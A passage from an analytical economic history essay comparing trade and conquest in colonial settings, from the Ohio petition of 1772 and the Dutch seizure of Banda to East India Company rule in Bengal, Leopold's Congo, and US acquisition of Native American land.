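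The handling of murders shows how this worked. French law required the killer's death, whereas Algonquian custom let the victim's relatives accept gifts or a captive to "cover" the dead. When an Algonquian killed a Frenchman, the two sides gradually settled on a compromise in which the killer's people handed him over and the French governor pardoned him. Each side could see this as roughly its own form of justice. The governor also gave presents every year and mediated quarrels, because his allies expected this of a "father". French officials kept parts of the fur trade going even at a loss, because ending it would have lost them the alliance.

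Around the Great Lakes, the exchange stayed tolerable for both sides because the French were too weak to compel their Native trading partners. Mutual need alone would not have been enough. In the Andes, the Spanish needed miners and the miners needed food and clothing, but the Spanish could force them to work.

The British tested this after they defeated the French in Canada in 1760. Their commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw no reason to keep paying for Indigenous nations' friendship, so he cut the supply of presents and gunpowder. In 1763 a coalition of nations, including the Ottawa under Pontiac, captured eight British forts. The British went back to giving presents. In October that year, George III issued a proclamation that reserved the land west of the Appalachian Mountains for Indigenous nations "for the present" and described leaving them undisturbed there as "essential to our interest".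 In 1772 his officials had to decide whether leaving them undisturbed still served that interest.

### The Ohio petition of 1772

The petition came from a group that included the London banker Thomas Walpole, Benjamin Franklin and the Philadelphia merchant Samuel Wharton. The Colonial Society's *The Resignation of Lord Hillsborough* describes them as "well-connected British and American land speculators". They wanted part of a large tract south of the Ohio River that the Crown had bought from the Six Nations (the Iroquois confederacy) at Fort Stanwix in 1768. Their original request was fairly modest. Lord Hillsborough, the minister responsible for the colonies, suggested that they ask for enough land for a separate colony, and they ended up asking for almost twenty million acres (Cherry 2025, *Vandalia Colony*).

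Hillsborough also presided over the Board of Trade, which advised the Crown on colonial affairs. In April 1772 the Board recommended refusing the grant. Its *Report of the Lords Commissioners for Trade and Plantations* is perhaps the clearest official comparison of trade and land from the period. The Board first argued that much of the tract lay beyond a boundary the Crown had agreed with the Six Nations and the Cherokee, and that the Crown had pledged nobody would settle there. It based its case against granting the rest of the land on British interests.

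Quoting its own advice from 1768, the Board argued that Britain had founded colonies in North America to increase its own commerce. Colonies on the coast fished, supplied timber and food to the Caribbean islands, and sent raw materials to Britain in exchange for manufactured goods. Farmers far inland would have no cheap way to send anything back, so they could not pay for British cloth and tools and would start making their own. Good soil would make this worse, because settlers could "earn an abundance for their own wants" without supplying Britain's, and people would leave the useful coastal colonies to join them.

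The fur trade depended "entirely upon the Indians being undisturbed" on their hunting grounds. The Board thought any colony would harm the trade, and expected the French and Spanish to get much of what was left of it because New Orleans would still be the best market.

In a letter, the commander of British forces in North America, probably General Thomas Gage, weighed settlement against trade in more detail. He doubted that Britain could settle such places without an Indian war and "fighting for every inch of ground". Trade, he argued, needed neither forts nor settlements. He said Indigenous people had given up the bow and now depended on British guns, powder and lead, so they would protect the traders who brought them for their own sakes. He thought Britain's only aim in the interior for the next century should be to get as much commerce as it could at the least expense. He mentioned "common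 justice and humanity", but based his argument on Britain's interests.

In terms of the decision rule, the general put the cost of conquest high and the land's value to Britain low. But the Board of Trade gave no figure for the fur trade's value, and much of its case was about control. It quoted the governor of Georgia, who feared that a large inland colony would become a "separate and independent people" and defy the king. These arguments concerned Britain's interests, so a settler could accept them and still want a farm on the Ohio.

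The petitioners had the report printed with a longer reply, in which Wharton and Franklin answered it paragraph by paragraph. Their strongest argument was about transport. During the last war, they wrote, it had cost 5s. 9d. to move a hundredweight (112 pounds) of goods from the port of Alexandria, on the Potomac, to Redstone Creek, beyond the mountains. That was little more than a halfpenny a pound, and a new road had since shortened the overland part from 70 miles to 40. Sending the same weight to London cost 4s. from Birmingham and 8s. from Sheffield. The Board's warning about colonies 1,500 miles from the sea came from its 1768 advice on proposals for Detroit, the Illinois country and the lower Ohio.

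The petitioners also promised useful exports, above all hemp for the navy's ropes. Britain was sending about 500 ships a year to Russia for hemp, twice as many as forty years earlier, and the petitioners claimed that it grew wild on the Ohio. The colony would cost the government nothing, because they would pay for its administration. Parliament, by contrast, had spent about £1 million on Nova Scotia, Georgia and the two Floridas. The petitioners also offered £10,460 for the land, as much as the Crown had paid for the whole Fort Stanwix purchase, although their tract was only a small part of it.

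Wharton and Franklin's answer on furs was weaker. They argued that no nation lived or hunted on the tract any longer, so a colony would disturb nobody. This ignored the people across the river. Their reply quotes a speech by Delaware, Munsee and Mohican leaders, who feared that the settlers might cross the Ohio "and drive us from our villages". The leaders asked the British to control their own people. Wharton and Franklin took this as complete approval of a new colony, but the speech as they printed it doesn't express that.

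Wharton and Franklin's strongest argument was that settlement had already happened. By their count, at least 5,000 families, or 30,000 people, were living on the land without any government. Pennsylvania had threatened to hang people who stayed on unpurchased Indian land, and soldiers had cleared the settlers from Redstone Creek, but they came back in greater numbers. The Board had already argued that large numbers were a reason to check settlement rather than encourage it. It wanted the governor of Virginia to keep refusing new grants beyond the 1763 line, and the king to issue another proclamation forbidding settlement there. Wharton and Franklin pointed out that settlers had ignored the earlier proclamations.

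The main weakness in the Board's calculation was that, even if Britain as a whole gained more from furs and coastal trade than from inland farms, the families crossing the mountains didn't share in the fur trade's profits and lost nothing if it declined. They compared a farm on the Ohio with land back east, where, according to Wharton and Franklin, large landholders were charging more than poor families could pay. Britain could choose trade over land only if it could hold back the settlers, and by 1772 it had been failing to do so for years.

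The Privy Council, the king's senior advisers, sided with the petitioners on 1 July 1772. Hillsborough resigned in August. The king then ordered the Board of Trade to draw up terms for the grant and a plan of government, according to the Board's *Journal, November 1772* (1937). In May 1773 the Board, now under Lord Dartmouth, supported the colony because the people living there needed a regular government. The petitioners named it Vandalia, in honour of Queen Charlotte's supposed descent from the Vandals.

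The Vandalia colony still needed the approval of the government's lawyers, and the plan stalled there. In January 1774 the solicitor general, Alexander Wedderburn, denounced Franklin before the Privy Council over some leaked letters from Massachusetts. According to Cherry, Wharton later sent word that Wedderburn had approved the colony on 1 May 1775, but that it would have to wait until the fighting in America ended. The war had begun on 19 April, and Britain never founded Vandalia.

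## What happened when traders gained the power to take?

The Dutch East India Company came to the Banda Islands, and the English East India Company to Bengal, to buy goods. Neither was driven there by settlers, and both used force to change the terms once they were strong enough. In the Congo, King Leopold II promised in 1885 to leave trade open to every nation. By 1892 he had reserved the rubber and ivory of much of the country for his own state and its partners. In all three places, people were willing to sell goods that Europeans wanted, but they lost the freedom to choose a buyer or refuse a price.

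### Nutmeg in the Banda Islands

The Banda Islands are small islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. In the early seventeenth century they supplied all the world's nutmeg and mace, the red covering of the nutmeg seed. About 15,000 people lived there. They had no king, and wealthy men called *orang kaya* led the villages. The islands grew too little food, so the Bandanese traded spices to Asian merchants for rice, sago and cloth.

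The Dutch wanted to be the only buyers. From 1602 they persuaded some of the *orang kaya* to sign contracts promising to sell only to them, at fixed prices. The islanders went on selling to other Asians and to the English, who traded from the outlying islands of Ai and Run. Other buyers often paid more, and a village that relied on the Dutch for rice might go hungry if the ships came late. The chiefs who signed also couldn't bind the ones who hadn't.

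In April 1609 the Dutch admiral Pieter Verhoeff landed 750 soldiers on the island of Neira to build a fort. Some of the *orang kaya* invited him to a meeting, where the Bandanese killed him and at least 26 of his men. The admiral's secretary, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, saw it happen, according to an Indonesian article published in translation by Histori Bersama. Coen, who told the company's directors that they could not trade without war, became their governor-general in 1617.

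According to another article from Histori Bersama, the 1609 killings and the broken contracts convinced Coen that the company could control the spice trade only by evicting or killing the Bandanese. By 1621 he had the means to do it. The company could send a fleet from its base at Batavia, now Jakarta. A 1619 treaty had made the English the company's nominal allies, and they did not defend the islanders who had sold to them.

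Coen attacked Great Banda, the main nutmeg island, with about 2,000 men. The Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* says that most of the dead had fled to the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship. The Dutch accused 44 chiefs of plotting to assassinate Coen, then tortured and executed them. They deported about 800 people to Batavia, and an unknown number escaped by boat. Only about 1,000 of the original 15,000 people remained. The other 14,000 include those who escaped and those whom the company enslaved, so the figure is not a death toll, although it is sometimes taken for one. Nobody knows how many died.

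The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who had to sell their whole crop to the company. Enslaved people did most of the work. The newcomers knew so little about nutmeg that the company later sent some of the deported Bandanese back to help. This plantation system lasted until 1873.

### Why a monopoly was worth a war

The Dutch fought for nutmeg they could already buy because merchants make little money from a good that anyone can buy and sell. Suppose a ton of nutmeg costs 20 to bring to Europe, with 10 going to the grower and 10 to shipping, and that Europeans buy 100 tons when the price is 20 and one ton less for every increase of 1. If any merchant can buy on Banda, competition pushes the price down to 20 and nobody earns more than an ordinary living. A company that controls the whole supply earns the most by selling only 50 tons.

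| | Price in Europe | Tons the company sells | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can buy on Banda | 20 | A share of 100 | 0 |
| Rivals still sell 30 tons | 55 | 35 | 1,225 |
| The company is the only seller | 70 | 50 | 2,500 |
| It also cuts the growers' pay from 10 to 4 | 67 | 53 | 2,809 |

Most of the profit comes from charging Europeans more. Paying the growers less adds only about 300. Rivals who sell 30 tons cut the profit in half. The better the monopoly works, the harder it is to enforce by contract. When nutmeg sells for 70 in Europe, a smuggler with the same shipping costs can offer a Bandanese grower up to 60 for what the company buys at 10. Each grower would have to refuse that offer every year to keep a promise a chief had made to the Dutch.

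In this example, open trade is worth 5,000 to European buyers, who would have paid more than 20 for most of the nutmeg they get. The company gains nothing extra from it, so *T*, the value of trade in the decision rule, is zero. The monopoly cuts the buyers' gain to 1,250 and gives the company 2,500, so a quarter of the total benefit disappears. The company still has a reason to fight, because the benefit destroyed by the war went to the buyers. Merchants can therefore have little reason to keep trade free even when it is very valuable.

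The company behaved like a seller that wanted scarcity. It banned clove trees on most of the islands it ruled to concentrate the crop on Ambon and control the supply. Its control of nutmeg lasted until the early nineteenth century. The shareholders and planters gained from this, while the Bandanese, the Asian merchants who had supplied them, and everyone in Europe who bought nutmeg lost.

### Bengal pays for its own exports

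Around 1700, as much as 40% of the cargo that the Dutch and English companies shipped from Asia to Europe came from Bengal, much of it fine cotton and silk cloth. Bengalis wanted few British goods, so the English company paid largely in silver. It sent out £6 million in the first half of the eighteenth century, according to Scroll.in, and as much as £680,000 in some years.

In June 1757 the company's army under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, at the battle of Plassey. Some of the nawab's own commanders had secretly agreed to betray him. The company put one of them, Mir Jafar, on the throne, and over the next eight years it installed a new nawab three more times. Its officers took presents each time. Romesh Chunder Dutt, an Indian nationalist historian, put the presents' total value at £2,169,665 in his *Economic History of British India* (1902), not counting another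 £3.8 million that the British claimed as compensation for losses. In 1764 the company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, who still ranked above the nawab. The next year the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

Clive forecast in a letter to the directors that September that this would bring in 250 lakhs of rupees in revenue (a lakh is 100,000). The company would spend at most 60 lakhs on its army and administration in peacetime, 42 on the nawab's allowance and 26 on tribute to the emperor. That would leave "a clear gain to the Company" of 122 lakhs, or £1,650,900 a year.

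The company never made that much in the next six years. The figures below, in thousands of pounds, come from a 1773 parliamentary report that Dutt reproduced. Revenue is net of collection costs, the nawab's allowance and the tribute.

| Year from May | Revenue | Army, administration and building | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 1,681 | 1,210 | 471 |
| 1766 | 2,528 | 1,274 | 1,254 |
| 1767 | 2,359 | 1,487 | 872 |
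| 1768 | 2,402 | 1,573 | 829 |
| 1769 | 2,089 | 1,753 | 337 |
| 1770 | 2,007 | 1,732 | 275 |

Clive's main mistake was to underestimate costs. He forecast 60 lakhs, or about £810,000, but by 1769 the company was spending more than twice that. The surplus averaged about £670,000, about 40% of his forecast. That was still a large sum for a company that had previously had to send silver to Bengal to buy anything there.

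From 1766 the company used part of the tax revenue to buy goods for export, a practice it called "the investment". The company might now pay a weaver for his cloth with money it had just collected from his neighbours. The cloth went to London and nothing came back in return. The company spent about £500,000 this way in the first year, and more than £1 million a year by the late 1770s. In 1783 a parliamentary committee concluded that the fleets arriving from India were carrying "the payment of a tribute". Harry Verelst, who governed Bengal after Clive, had been warning the directors about this since 1767. By his count, Bengal exported £6.3 million of goods from 1766 to 1768 and imported £624,000.

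Power also changed how the company dealt with producers. In 1769 the directors told their officials to encourage raw silk production in Bengal and discourage the making of silk cloth, which competed with British weavers' work. They wanted silk winders to work in the company's factories, and recommended severe penalties to stop them from working at home.

### The famine and the tax collectors

The rains failed in 1769, and by the following May officials were reporting that over a third of the people in one district had died. Dutt quotes an official estimate that a third of Bengal's people died, or about ten million deaths. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) gives a similar share, about 30%, but of a population of ten million, which would mean three million deaths. The company did not cut the land tax. Warren Hastings, the new governor, told the directors in 1772 that collections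 in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. He explained that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue to its old level.

In theory, the company had an encompassing interest in Bengal's harvests. Verelst had written before the famine that lower rents would have encouraged cultivation. But the people deciding how much to take had more pressing concerns. Shareholders had pushed for higher dividends as soon as they heard about the new revenue, and the British government wanted £400,000 a year. The officials in Bengal planned to make their money and go home. In 1783, Edmund Burke told Parliament that these young Englishmen were "birds of prey and passage", whereas earlier conquerors had settled in India and so had to live with the damage they did.

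### How large was the drain?

Indian nationalists later called the flow of unpaid goods a "drain of wealth", and historians still argue about its size and effects. The simplest measure is the value of India's exports to Britain minus the value of what Britain sent in return. *India's contribution to the British balance of payments, 1757-1812* (Cuenca Esteban, 2006) calculates this from the company's trade records. From 1762 to 1775, the company shipped home Indian goods worth an average of £747,000 a year. It sent out £360,000 a year in goods and stores, and only £16,000 in gold and silver. Its shipments to India therefore covered only about half the value of the goods it brought home.

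Officials and private traders also sent money home through foreign companies and the trade with China. When this money is included, net transfers to Britain averaged £546,000 a year from 1762 to 1775 and £1.8 million a year from 1793 to 1802. Cuenca Esteban chose his assumptions to keep these figures low.

Nogues-Marco took a different approach, using the company's debts. When the company imported more from India than it had paid for, it often covered the gap by borrowing. In 1833 Parliament made Indian taxpayers responsible for all the company's debts, including the commercial ones, and for its shareholders' dividends. She calculated that by 1858 the unpaid exports charged to India in this way had added up, over decades, to 13% of one year's Indian output.

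Her estimate also depends on separating the company's trading debts from its debts as a government. She worked out how much it had borrowed to govern and treated the rest as commercial. She explains that the company mixed the two in its accounts, so some war debt may have been counted as commercial, or the reverse. For the years around 1800, though, her method gives about £1.8 million a year, close to Cuenca Esteban's figure. Irfan Habib, a Marxist historian, arrived at about £2.6 million, but Cuenca Esteban thinks Habib's figures are unreliable because they rest on official trade values at outdated prices.

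Historians disagree more sharply about what the drain did to India. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks the drain is hard even to define, and he attributes Indian poverty to a long-lasting shortage of land and capital relative to labour. Another historian, Morris D. Morris, argued that India around 1800 lacked the conditions for an industrial revolution regardless of who ruled it. Bengali farmers would have paid heavy taxes even without the British, since the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb had claimed half of the harvest in the late seventeenth century.

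These are good objections to blaming the company for all of India's later poverty, but they don't explain away the transfer. The nawabs and their nobles had spent most of Bengal's taxes in Bengal, and Mughal rulers sometimes cancelled taxes in a famine. The company sent much of the money abroad and kept collecting taxes during famine. Whatever the effect on India's growth over the next century, people in Bengal gave up goods worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year and got nothing in return.

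### Rubber in the Congo Free State

At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed that merchants of every nation could trade freely in the Congo basin, and that no government there could grant a monopoly. This agreement bound Leopold's new Congo Free State. Dutch, Belgian and other firms were already buying ivory and palm oil from Africans along the river.

Leopold had gone deeply into debt over the Congo, and the free trade he had promised earned him little. In September 1891 he issued a secret decree telling officials to secure ivory and rubber for the state. The officials ordered Africans to stop selling these goods to merchants. The trading firms protested, and in October 1892 Leopold left some regions open to them but kept others as the state's private domain, where private traders could not collect rubber. This domain included the valleys of several large tributaries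 of the Congo. He granted parts of it to concession companies, including the Société Anversoise, which got the Mongala valley, and the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (Abir), which got the Lopori and Maringa valleys.

Leopold justified this by declaring that all land Africans did not live on or farm was vacant and therefore belonged to the state. Wild rubber grew in the forest, so by this argument it belonged to the state too, and a merchant who bought it from a villager was handling stolen goods. Leopold could then say that trade in the Congo was still free, although the villagers had nothing left that they were allowed to sell.

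The decrees would have had little effect without an army. Leopold built up the Force Publique, in which European officers commanded African soldiers, and by the late 1890s it had about 19,000 men. *After Red Rubber*, a study of the early Belgian Congo, explains that a concession gave a company exclusive rights to the land's products and some of the duties of a government. The company could therefore demand rubber as a tax rather than buy it.

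In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild described how officials forced villagers to collect rubber. They set a quota, typically three or four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks, which could take most of his time to meet. They posted armed guards in the villages, held women hostage until the men delivered, and had people flogged for falling short. Soldiers burned villages that refused. Officers who wanted proof that their men weren't wasting bullets made them cut a hand from each person they killed, and some soldiers cut hands from the living to make up the number.

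Rising demand for rubber made the system very profitable. The price rose through the 1890s as manufacturers used more rubber for tyres, hoses and insulation, and by the end of the decade it earned the state far more than ivory, according to Lumen Learning. Hochschild reports that in 1897 Abir spent 1.35 francs to gather a kilogram of rubber and ship it to Antwerp, where it sold for as much as 10 francs. Abir's shares rose nearly thirtyfold in six years. The state owned a large part of several concession companies, so Leopold profited from their sales as well as his own.

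Congolese rubber came mostly from wild vines. A collector could tap a vine and come back later, but cutting it down gave more rubber at once. A man whose wife was a hostage had no reason to save the vine for next year. Few vines survived near the collecting posts, so people had to walk further into the forest to fill the same quota and had even less time to grow food.

The companies had little reason to be patient either. High prices were encouraging planters elsewhere to grow rubber trees, and the price of wild rubber would fall once those trees matured. As in the model of resource wars, an owner that expects to lose the benefit of a resource takes what it can now.

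Abir's rubber ran so short that collection broke down by 1906, before Belgium seriously debated the Congo. The historian Robert Harms found that attempts at reform had no effect in Abir's case, contrary to the usual account that British and Belgian reformers ended the system. The reformers did help force Leopold to hand the colony to Belgium in 1908, but forced labour continued under the new government. *After Red Rubber* describes officials routinely forcing people to work for private companies between 1908 and 1914, although the law now banned it.

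### Why the three outcomes differed

The takers all wanted to get rid of other buyers. Hunters around Hudson Bay got better prices when French traders were near, as did Bandanese growers who could sell to the English and Congolese villagers who could sell to Dutch merchants. Once one buyer controlled the place by force, it could set the price. What it then did with the inhabitants depended on how easily it could manage without them, and on whether it wanted goods, labour or land.

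On Banda the company wanted nutmeg, and the trees would keep bearing fruit whoever tended them. Other people could learn the work, even if they needed some help at first. There were about 15,000 islanders, few enough to remove, and their islands were small enough to guard. Removing them also solved the smuggling problem, because enslaved workers had no crop of their own to sell.

Nobody could have done this in Bengal. Dutt put the population at 30 million, and the company had only a small staff of British officials. Its revenue came from peasants' harvests, and the cloth came from weavers whose skill took years to learn. The nawabs had also left it a working tax system, with landlords who already collected from the villages, so it made sense to keep all this going and take a share. Although the company needed a population, it didn't need any particular person in it. It could lose perhaps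 a third of Bengal's people and still collect more than before.

In the Congo, wild rubber vines grew scattered through an enormous forest, and only people who knew the forest could find enough of them. Leopold could not bring in outsiders on the scale needed. Few local people had money to tax, so the state took their labour directly. Collectors as a group were hard to replace, but when one village was exhausted, an agent could turn to the next. He also had no long-term income to protect, because the vines were running out.

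Whether the growers could be replaced is only part of the explanation. The Dutch company wanted a monopoly on cloves as much as on nutmeg, and enslaved workers could presumably have picked cloves too. Yet on Ambon it left the villagers on their land and made them deliver their crop at a fixed price. How it treated growers seems to have depended partly on whether it could stop them from selling to anyone else. On Hoamoal, a nearby peninsula, people kept supplying the company's rivals and fought its attempts to stop them. In the 1650s the company cut down the clove trees there and deported the inhabitants.

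## Why did the United States move from buying land to forcing its surrender?

The Dutch East India Company went to war to become the only buyer of Banda's nutmeg, whereas the United States made itself the only lawful buyer of Native American land by statute. Under the Non-Intercourse Act of 1790, a sale of Indian land was valid only if the owners made it in a public treaty with the federal government. The British proclamation of 1763 had contained a similar rule. Both measures shut out rival buyers, but they also recognised Native nations as owners who could refuse to sell.

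Even after a deal with a European power, the United States still had to buy the land from these owners. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) points out that when the United States paid France for Louisiana in 1803, it got only the sole right to negotiate with the Native nations who held the land. Federal soldiers began marching people off land they had refused to sell long before 1871, when Congress declared that it would no longer recognise any Indian nation as a power the United States could make treaties with.

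### The price of an Indian war

By 1790, according to Carlos and colleagues, the federal government had concluded that buying land cost less than seizing it. The government had little money and almost no army, and it feared that Native nations would side with the British in Canada. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), the legal scholar Eric Kades quotes several Americans who reasoned this way. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win only land, which the country could buy for less. The public finance writer Pelatiah Webster argued in 1791 that nobody had ever gained anything from such a war.

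In November 1791, Native warriors in what is now Ohio defeated an army under General Arthur St. Clair. According to *A Thousand Slain* (Windisch, 2018), the battle wiped out more than half of the US Army and was three times as deadly as Custer's Last Stand.

Less than five months later, Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson wrote to David Campbell, a judge in what is now Tennessee, about settlers encroaching on Indian land. Jefferson thought an Indian war too serious to risk "merely to gratify a few intruders", whose settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He expected that the government would always prefer to send soldiers against the intruders, which he considered fairer and cheaper than fighting the Indians.

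Jefferson had noticed that the people who wanted the land would not be the ones paying for the war. In a 1791 letter, reprinted in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, he recommended buying peace with "eternal bribes". He reckoned that the money spent on that year's military expedition would have bought generous presents for a century. He also worried that people who loved having troops would use even the smallest Indian raid as an excuse to raise them.

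Soldiers struggled to keep settlers off Native land. In the 1780s, General Josiah Harmar evicted Americans from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept arriving, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, wrote that settlers encroached, Indians killed some of them, and the revenge often harmed innocent people (Papers of the War Department, 2011).

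### Who pays for the fighting?

Anderson and McChesney wanted to explain why relations that began fairly peacefully turned to war. They modeled war much as economists model a lawsuit that goes to trial, as a costly failure to settle. Benson later applied this raid-or-trade model to the Plains.

As in Fearon's account, fighting becomes more likely if one side misjudges the other's strength or if agreements are hard to make or enforce. Plains nations followed the bison over ranges with no clear boundaries, according to an account of the model in The American Conservative, so a buyer could not be sure whom to pay or whether paying would settle the matter. Finally, the likelihood of fighting depends on how much the people who decide whether to fight would lose by it.

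Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a New York Times summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles became much more common while treaties stopped. An older history reprinted by AccessGenealogy counts 1,065 actions between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891, or about 40 a year.

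Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army the United States built up during the Mexican War of 1846–48. Before then, settlers who wanted to take land by force usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A professional army let them pass the danger and expense to other people. In a later book, quoted in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS* (Birzer 2017), Anderson wrote that the army also employed officers and "military bureaucrats, whose career and budgets were advanced by fighting wars".

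Suppose, for example, that a tract of land is worth 100 to a group of settlers. Its owners would sell it for 40, and taking it by force would cost 120. Suppose also that the settlers pay a twentieth of all federal taxes.

| Who pays | Settlers' gain from buying | Settlers' gain from war |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers pay for either course | 60 | −20 |
| Taxpayers pay for war, settlers for land | 60 | 94 |
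| Taxpayers pay for either course | 98 | 94 |

If taxpayers will pay for a war but not for land, the settlers will want a war, even though it costs the country more than the land is worth. If the settlers had to pay for the war too, they would buy the land or do without it.

But the last row fits the United States better than the one above it. Under the act of 1790, only the federal government could buy Indian land, so taxpayers already paid the purchase price. In the example, settlers would still slightly prefer a treaty if they could get one. The army matters most when the owners refuse to sell. Settlers who have to fight for themselves will then give up, because a war would leave them 20 worse off, but if taxpayers pay for the army, settlers gain 94 by demanding a war.

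The timing is a bigger problem for Anderson and McChesney's explanation. Settlers were trying to pass on the cost of Indian wars long before the 1840s. Georgia ratified the Constitution to get federal help in its war with the Creek, according to Ablavsky (2014). The United States also had a regular army before the Mexican War, about 6,000 strong in the 1820s, and used it to expel Native nations in the 1830s.

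The army's strength also began a decade of decline in 1867, according to an Army history hosted by ibiblio, even as the fighting intensified. This objection is weaker, because the army was still much larger than before the Mexican War. According to AccessGenealogy's reprint, the Indian campaigns employed about 16,000 troops on average, nearly twice the size of the whole regular army in 1845.

The army also grew as Americans were moving onto the Plains and into the mining country beyond, where Anderson and McChesney's own model predicts more fighting because land claims were less clear, so counts by decade can't separate the effect of the army from that of location.

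### What a treaty could conceal

A more basic weakness of counting treaties and battles is that it treats every treaty as an alternative to force, when many depended on force. Kades accepts that the United States took little land in open battle, but calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy. He argues that American officials used whatever mix of payment, trickery and threats would get the land most cheaply.

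He illustrates the bargaining with a simple game. A peaceful transfer of land creates a gain of 10 for the two sides to divide, and each side can be tough or conciliatory. In each cell below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is the Native nation's.

| | Nation is tough | Nation is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States is tough | 2, 0 (war) | 9, 1 |
| United States is conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

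War wastes 8 of the 10, so neither side wants it. If a nation is convinced that the United States will fight, it does better to give in and get 1 than to fight and get nothing. But if the United States is convinced that the nation will fight, it does better to give in and get 3 than to fight and get 2. The outcome therefore depends on which side can convince the other that it won't back down. War was expensive for the United States too, so its threats were not always believable, and it had reason to use other methods as well.

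One tactic was to set sellers against each other. In 1804 William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, wanted land that both the Delaware and the Piankashaw claimed. Neither would sell at first. He got the Delaware to agree, and the Piankashaw signed less than two weeks later because they feared losing the payments. Harrison also bribed chiefs, on Jefferson's advice. He had far more practice at negotiating, with 13 treaties between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might take part in two or three in a lifetime.

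American negotiators also made threats. In 1809 the Miami told Harrison they would sell only for the price land fetched among Americans. He replied that he would "extinguish the council fire", which meant ending the talks and implied war. In 1820 Andrew Jackson told the Choctaw he would make war on them and destroy their nation if they refused to give up land. James Gadsden, who helped negotiate a treaty with the Seminole in 1823, admitted afterwards that they would never have agreed voluntarily. They signed because they believed the United States was able and willing to force them.

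All of these treaties come from decades that look peaceful in Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles. The United States used the Treaty of New Echota to expel the Cherokee in the 1830s, but it would add only one treaty and no battles to such a count.

Some treaties also replaced earlier ones that the United States had broken, usually to shrink a nation's remaining territory. In parts of the country, as many as five separate treaties, laws or executive orders covered the same land. A large number of treaties can therefore reflect broken promises rather than Native people repeatedly choosing to sell.

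Other agreements never took effect. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and reserving 8.5 million for themselves. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that once it paid to mine there, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". Sixty years earlier, Jefferson had expected the army to expel intruders from Native land.

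Some negotiation also continued after treaties ended in 1871. The House of Representatives had grown tired of paying for treaties that only the president and the Senate controlled. After that, the government acquired land through laws and executive orders. Some of these followed talks with the people concerned, which a count of treaties leaves out.

### When the terms got worse

The wording of the agreements is another way to follow the change. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling summarises his study of about 600 documents signed between 1784 and 1911. His collection is larger than the roughly 368 ratified treaties counted in American Indian magazine's *1871* because it includes later agreements and some that Congress never approved.

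Spirling wanted to know whether the reform of 1871 had changed the deals that Native nations got. He used a computer to measure how similar the documents' wording was, and found that most of the important variation fell along a single scale, which ran from relatively mild agreements to those that demanded the most land and resources. He checked his reading of the scale against the documents' words and against well-known examples.

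He found little change in 1871. Terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, and *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the full study, attributes the worsening over the century to the growing economic and military power of the United States. The scale measures only the written terms, so it doesn't show whether the government kept its promises or how the payments compared with the value of the land. But it does capture differences between treaties that a simple count would miss.

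The change began in the 1820s, too early for the army of the Mexican War to have caused it. By then, Native nations east of the Mississippi could no longer count on British help, as many had before the War of 1812 ended, and the population of the United States had more than tripled since 1780. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court also held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. The ruling protected the government from competing bids, as Kades emphasises, and made the nations' title weaker than the full ownership that earlier officials had recognised.

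Carlos and colleagues also found that land changed hands sooner where more settlers lived nearby. They looked at when a Native nation first gave up land in each modern county. A county was more likely to change hands in a given decade if a neighbouring county already had a larger settler population, even when they compared counties with similar numbers of settlers of their own. This may be partly because some settlers moved to places where they expected the government to acquire land soon.

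The government's terms for Native land became harsher as settlement spread. Owners whose property is secure can usually ask more for their land when more people want it, so the harsher terms suggest that settlers did more to strengthen the government's threats than to raise the price.

Settlers could also make land less valuable to its owners. Farming and hunting around new settlements drove away the deer and other game that Native communities relied on, and Kades argues that this pushed them to sell early and cheaply. Disease also lowered prices by killing people who might have defended the land. Neither process required government threats, though Kades thinks American land laws encouraged settlement in ways that took full advantage of both.

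Settlers also put pressure on Congress, which responded by giving squatters the right to buy public land they had occupied illegally. Railways added to the demand for land. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 granted land along the route to the companies building the line, although much of it still belonged to Native nations. The act required the government to end those nations' titles "as rapidly as may be". When the railway was finished in 1869, part of it in Nevada still crossed land that its Native owners had not given up.

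These changes make it unlikely that a single decision or institution moved the United States from buying land to taking it. By the 1820s, the balance of power had shifted against Native nations, and the government was already using treaties to exploit that shift. A larger army may help explain why so much fighting occurred after 1850, but not why Native nations had started getting worse terms for their land a generation earlier.

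### Georgia and Michigan

The Cherokee in Georgia lived much as Americans said they wanted Native people to live. They had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they were farmers, some of whom owned slaves. None of this made them harder to replace. Their cleared fields and the discovery of gold made their land more attractive to Georgians.

Georgia thought the federal government was acquiring Indian land too slowly, so it passed laws to take control of Cherokee territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which for the first time provided money to move eastern nations across the Mississippi. The Cherokee challenged Georgia's laws in the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court described them as a "domestic dependent nation" and declined to hear their case, but in a second case the following year it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. President Jackson,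 who supported removal, did not make Georgia comply.

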